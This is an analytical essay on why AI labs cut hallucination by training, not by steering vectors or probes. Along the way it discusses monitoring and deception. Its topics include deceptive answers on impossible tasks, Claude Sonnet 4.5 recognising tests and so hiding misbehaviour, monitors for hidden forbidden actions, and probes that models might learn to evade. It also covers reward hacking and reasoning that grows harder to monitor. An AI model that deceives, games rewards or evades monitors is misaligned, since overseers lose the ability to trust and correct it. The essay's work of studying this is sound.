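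In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, against 20 for GPT-5.5. A score of 44 allows at most 28% wrong answers, so Astra's wrong-answer share was at least 9 points below GPT-5.5's. These outside figures don't show whether Astra knew more, abstained more, or both.

The falls in error rate for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6.1 Terra were reported without matching counts of claims or abstentions, so we can't tell how much of each fall came from more accurate claims and how much from fewer claims or more abstentions. If both Terra models ran at low effort, as Blake's wording suggests, longer reasoning is unlikely to explain much of the fall for Terra.

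### What the companies gave as causes

OpenAI's clearest statement on reducing hallucination is in the GPT-5 card, which says this was one focus of training. The company worked on teaching the models to browse effectively and on "reducing hallucinations when the models are relying on their own internal knowledge". Unlike Meta with Llama 3, OpenAI does not describe the examples or rewards it used for the second.

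OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking with an abstention reward, which the card describes in its section on deception. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Some coding tasks needed hardware that was missing, some web tools returned only error codes, and some questions referred to an image that was not there.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
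|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Abstentions on AbstentionBench, where abstaining is right | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the large gains on them are unsurprising. AbstentionBench, which other researchers built, is a better test of whether the habit carries over to new kinds of unanswerable question, and the gain there was only nine points. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's abstentions rose by only about five points. Rewarding honesty about impossible tasks evidently did not teach the model to admit ignorance of facts in general.

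The GPT-5 system card doesn't mention probes, steering vectors or any other method that works on activations in its section on hallucination or its list of measures against deception. This is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't consider such methods worth crediting for GPT-5, but weaker evidence that it didn't use them, since a system card is not a complete account of how a model was made. It isn't evidence about the later models or about Anthropic and Google.

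More stored knowledge may explain lower error rates, but this is an inference. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. A larger run plausibly gives a model more facts, which would lower its errors, but OpenAI's remark was about scale, not hallucination. Artificial Analysis similarly suggested in 2025 that the first place of xAI's Grok 4 on accuracy might be partly due to its size, 3 trillion parameters, and the computing power spent on pretraining.

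The inference that Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to abstain is better supported, because the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers show the change directly. They don't show how Google produced it, since abstention fine-tuning, a reward that penalizes wrong answers, a changed instruction or a filter on the model's activations could each lead to the same shares.

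## Why labs relied on training rather than internal intervention

The evidence that labs lowered hallucination by training their models is stronger than the evidence that they did so without altering activations. OpenAI credited training for GPT-5's lower error rates, and Meta and Microsoft described how they trained downloadable models to abstain. The claim that labs did not use probes or steering vectors rests mostly on the labs not mentioning them.

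AI companies leave a lot undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores OpenAI on what it discloses, gave it 0 for explaining how it acquired the data behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said only that the data included public information and material from partners, users and trainers. A company that discloses so little about its data might also use a probe without mentioning it.

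When a company lists its other measures against hallucination, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, not mentioning internal intervention is stronger evidence that it didn't use any. Downloadable models offer another check, because people can run them without any steering vector or filter the developer might add when serving them. One such model, GLM-5.2, had a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Unless the hosted version differed from the published weights, this result shows that a low rate doesn't require intervention at run time. The developer could still have built a similar change into the weights, as CASAL does.

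Timing matters too. OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro by February 2026, when Goodfire still described its hallucination work as forthcoming. Neither company could have copied Goodfire's method from a paper for those models, though its own researchers might have had the same idea.

### What the interpretability teams were working on

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how its interpretability team changed its priorities. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but progress was disappointing. It turned to problems it considers critical to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It also decided to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those fail.

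The Google DeepMind team's main example is a case where training data was hard to get. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Steering suited this problem because it is very hard to write test scenarios that a capable model will take for real ones. For other problems, the team says, "Often baselines like fine-tuning or improving our data suffice."

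Hallucination looks like one of those other problems, because a developer can collect a hundred thousand trivia questions with known answers, sample the model on each, and see which ones it gets wrong. Under the team's own rule, the developer would start with that data.

The same team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that probes built on them would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still credits the technique with unexpected discoveries, including that models represent whether they know facts about an entity. But it argues that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

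A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

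Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. The monitoring work concerns misalignment that a model does not put into words, such as hiding a forbidden action, which is a different kind of failure from inventing a birth year. Another Anthropic team is at least partly responsible for making Claude honest, and its researchers build "methods, environments, and datasets" for training, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page.

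The two teams' statements suggest that labs relied on training because the people best able to build internal interventions were busy with problems that training data could not solve. Neither team presents its priorities as a judgment on steering against hallucination.

### Steering adds no facts

A fixed steering vector cannot supply a missing fact such as Tilda Marrowby's birth year, so a developer who wants more correct answers needs another method. This explanation is consistent with the fall in wrong answers from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which came from more correct answers. It does not explain the fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came from more abstentions, because a vector could in principle have produced those.

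Neither steering nor abstention fine-tuning adds facts, so that limit alone can't explain why a lab would prefer training. A stronger reason is that reinforcement learning can improve recall and abstention in the same run, as TruthRL did on Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Roy and colleagues recovered no facts by steering.

### Changing a reward is easier

Leading labs already train their models on huge numbers of scored answers. OpenAI describes its o-series models, which include o3, as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Such a lab already has the questions, graders and computing budget it needs. To discourage doubtful answers, it only has to lower the score for a wrong one. Training then produces a new set of weights, which the lab tests and releases like any other.

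A lab that uses a steering vector has to choose a layer and a strength for one particular set of weights, and recheck both after every update. It then has to add the vector in the software that answers every user, including those who want a poem or help with a spreadsheet. Adding it takes almost no computing power, and most of the work is checking that it does no harm across everything people use the model for.

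Rewards for abstention are easy to write down but hard to get working. Researchers have seen models collapse into refusing everything, training algorithms cancel out the effect of the penalty's size, and a crude grader teach a model to abstain almost always. A lab may have solved these problems privately, but they make convenience a weaker explanation for labs' reliance on training than it first appears.

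Convenience also doesn't explain why a lab would leave out a probe that only reads activations. Anthropic's production monitors show that reading activations on live traffic is feasible, and the probe filter that Zhang and colleagues tested took little compute to run. The obstacle may be that chatbots usually display an answer while the model is writing it, so a filter that scores the finished answer would either delay the text or withdraw something the user has already read. A probe that stops the model mid-sentence avoids this, but the one Obeso and colleagues tested lost about half of the correct answers.

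### Small models and side effects

Goodfire reduced hallucination in a model with 12 billion parameters, while Grok 4 has 3 trillion, 250 times as many. Most other experiments on steering and factual errors also used models small enough for outsiders to run. Steering often damaged unrelated abilities.

The models studied are small partly because many of the researchers who publish are academics, who can't access the internals of Claude or Gemini. The companies can, and Anthropic has repeatedly applied internal methods to its own large models, for example by steering Sonnet 4.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude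 Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, without stating this in its output.

Some researchers now doubt that model size is much of an obstacle to understanding a model's internals. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image-recognition network made sense to people, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took steering vectors directly from single neurons in downloadable models. These steered behavior about as well as trained vectors and needed no labelled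 examples.

However, being able to interpret a model's neurons doesn't make steering safe. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 during an audit, where a side effect such as clumsier prose would have harmed nobody. Even there, Google DeepMind notes, a core difficulty is verifying that the behavior changed for the intended reason and not through a side effect. In a product, the same vector would affect every conversation. Side effects are therefore a good reason for a lab not to ship a hallucination vector, but they are a weak objection to probes, which don't change an answer unless it fails the check.

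### What the headline numbers reward

The main score on AA-Omniscience is TruthRL's reward averaged over a test and multiplied by 100. A lab that wanted to rank higher could train directly on this formula, adjusting every weight in the model. Someone tuning a steering vector for the same score can adjust little more than the layer and the strength.

Google's results are what we would expect from training towards such a score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained much more than its predecessor and lost almost no accuracy. OpenAI's results are not, because GPT-5.5 abstained less than GPT-5. OpenAI's announcements count false claims in long answers, a measure that improves when a model leaves out doubtful details. Training with a grader that checks claims can teach a model to leave them out, but the published figures don't show that this happened.

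Steering a model towards abstention would also lower most headline hallucination rates, so a measure favors training over steering only if it also penalizes lost correct answers. The main AA-Omniscience score does this, but the hallucination rate does not.

### Keeping probes as monitors

A lab that expects models' written reasoning to become less informative will depend more on internal monitors such as probes. It therefore has a reason not to use probes as training rewards, since a model might learn to evade them. This concern does not apply to a probe that withholds doubtful answers at run time or to a steering vector, because neither changes the model's weights.

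This argument also applies less to hallucination probes than to deception probes, because developers have no other way to check for deception. There is little direct evidence that a lab rejected probe rewards for hallucination for this reason, so the argument better explains labs' general caution than any particular release.

Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. This would help if the two sets fail in different ways. But both read the same activations, so training that changes how a model represents dishonesty could make both fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary training can cause this failure in a deception probe even when the model isn't trained against that probe.

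### Undisclosed use, and use for diagnosis

A lab may have used a probe in training or in its product without disclosing it, though a company that had cut hallucination with a striking new technique would have some reason to advertise it. Goodfire did so, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in early 2026, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire leaders.

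The evidence that labs use internal methods to diagnose problems is much better. It includes Anthropic's audits and OpenAI's announcement in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of four outside groups working inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI describes Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements.

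This arrangement came too late to explain the declines OpenAI had already reported, most recently for GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Hallucination doesn't seem to have prompted OpenAI's interest either. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

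Diagnosis can still lead to a change in training. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with the data and code used to make them, described a project in which Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behavior. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader gains. If a lab used this approach to reduce invented facts, its system card could truthfully credit better data, even though the lab had used an interpretability tool to find which data to change.

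### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Goodfire argues that labs should use interpretability during training, an approach it calls *intentional design*. It objects that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again without seeing what the model learns from each example.

Its illustration is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the maths and also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To see this coming, Goodfire breaks up the effect of the text using a sparse autoencoder. For each latent it computes

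influence = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

Here a is how active the latent is at a token, and d is the latent's fixed list of numbers. The *gradient*, g, measures how a small change in each activation would affect the training error. In the example, the text affected latents for maths and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then keep the maths and discard the rest, or have a language model choose according to written principles.

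Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient g does not work, because training still makes the pirate text more probable in another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but says that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviors. It also warns that the meaning of a model's parts can change during training, which would make the interpretability tools outdated.

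Training a model to answer "I don't know" to a question about Marrowby could teach it to abstain when it can't recall a fact, or to abstain on questions about nineteenth-century tradespeople. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't let a developer choose between these lessons, and a model that learns the second will refuse questions it could answer. Intentional design might let the developer keep only the first, but Goodfire hasn't demonstrated this. Its hallucination experiment used the simpler approach of turning probe scores into a reward.

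The more practical argument for probes is that Goodfire's cost far less than a grader with web search. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a similar case for detection, using probes that catch models cheating to earn a reward and are cheap enough to run in real time. However, Goodfire's saving on hallucination depends on what a developer pays for web searches. Google owns a search engine, and every large lab runs its own grading models, so these labs would probably save less than Goodfire did.

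The Cognitive Revolution's host reports that Goodfire's leaders called the company's techniques immature and agreed that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models today. If so, the gap between the labs' methods and Goodfire's may close as the tools improve.

### Findings that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
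| Steering adds no facts | At equal coverage, a trained frontier model gives more correct answers than a steered copy | The two give equally many |
| Rewards are easier to change | Labs keep to rewards even where a probe filter does equally well | Labs add filters once those match training |
| Side effects on large models | A vector strong enough to cut wrong answers also lowers scores in maths or coding | A frontier model keeps those scores under steering |
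| Headline measures favor training | Abstention rises on the public benchmarks but not on new kinds of question | It rises equally on both |
| Probes are worth more as monitors | A long run with probe rewards blinds other probes, and a run without them does not | Both runs leave the other probes working |
| Undisclosed use | Errors rise when a lab switches off an internal monitor | A full account of training and serving contains no such step |

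A lab could test several of these at once. It would make three copies of a large model that has had no abstention training. It would train the first with a reward for abstaining, add a steering vector to the second, and add a probe filter to the third. After matching their coverage, it would count each copy's correct answers, run its usual tests of general ability, and check whether a deception probe that was not used in training still works.

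Finding out whether labs use internal intervention without disclosing it requires access to their records. OpenAI's embedded assessors may be the first outsiders able to find out. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives them model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the text that Mowshowitz quotes. But their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so nobody has yet asked them to find out why the models hallucinate less.
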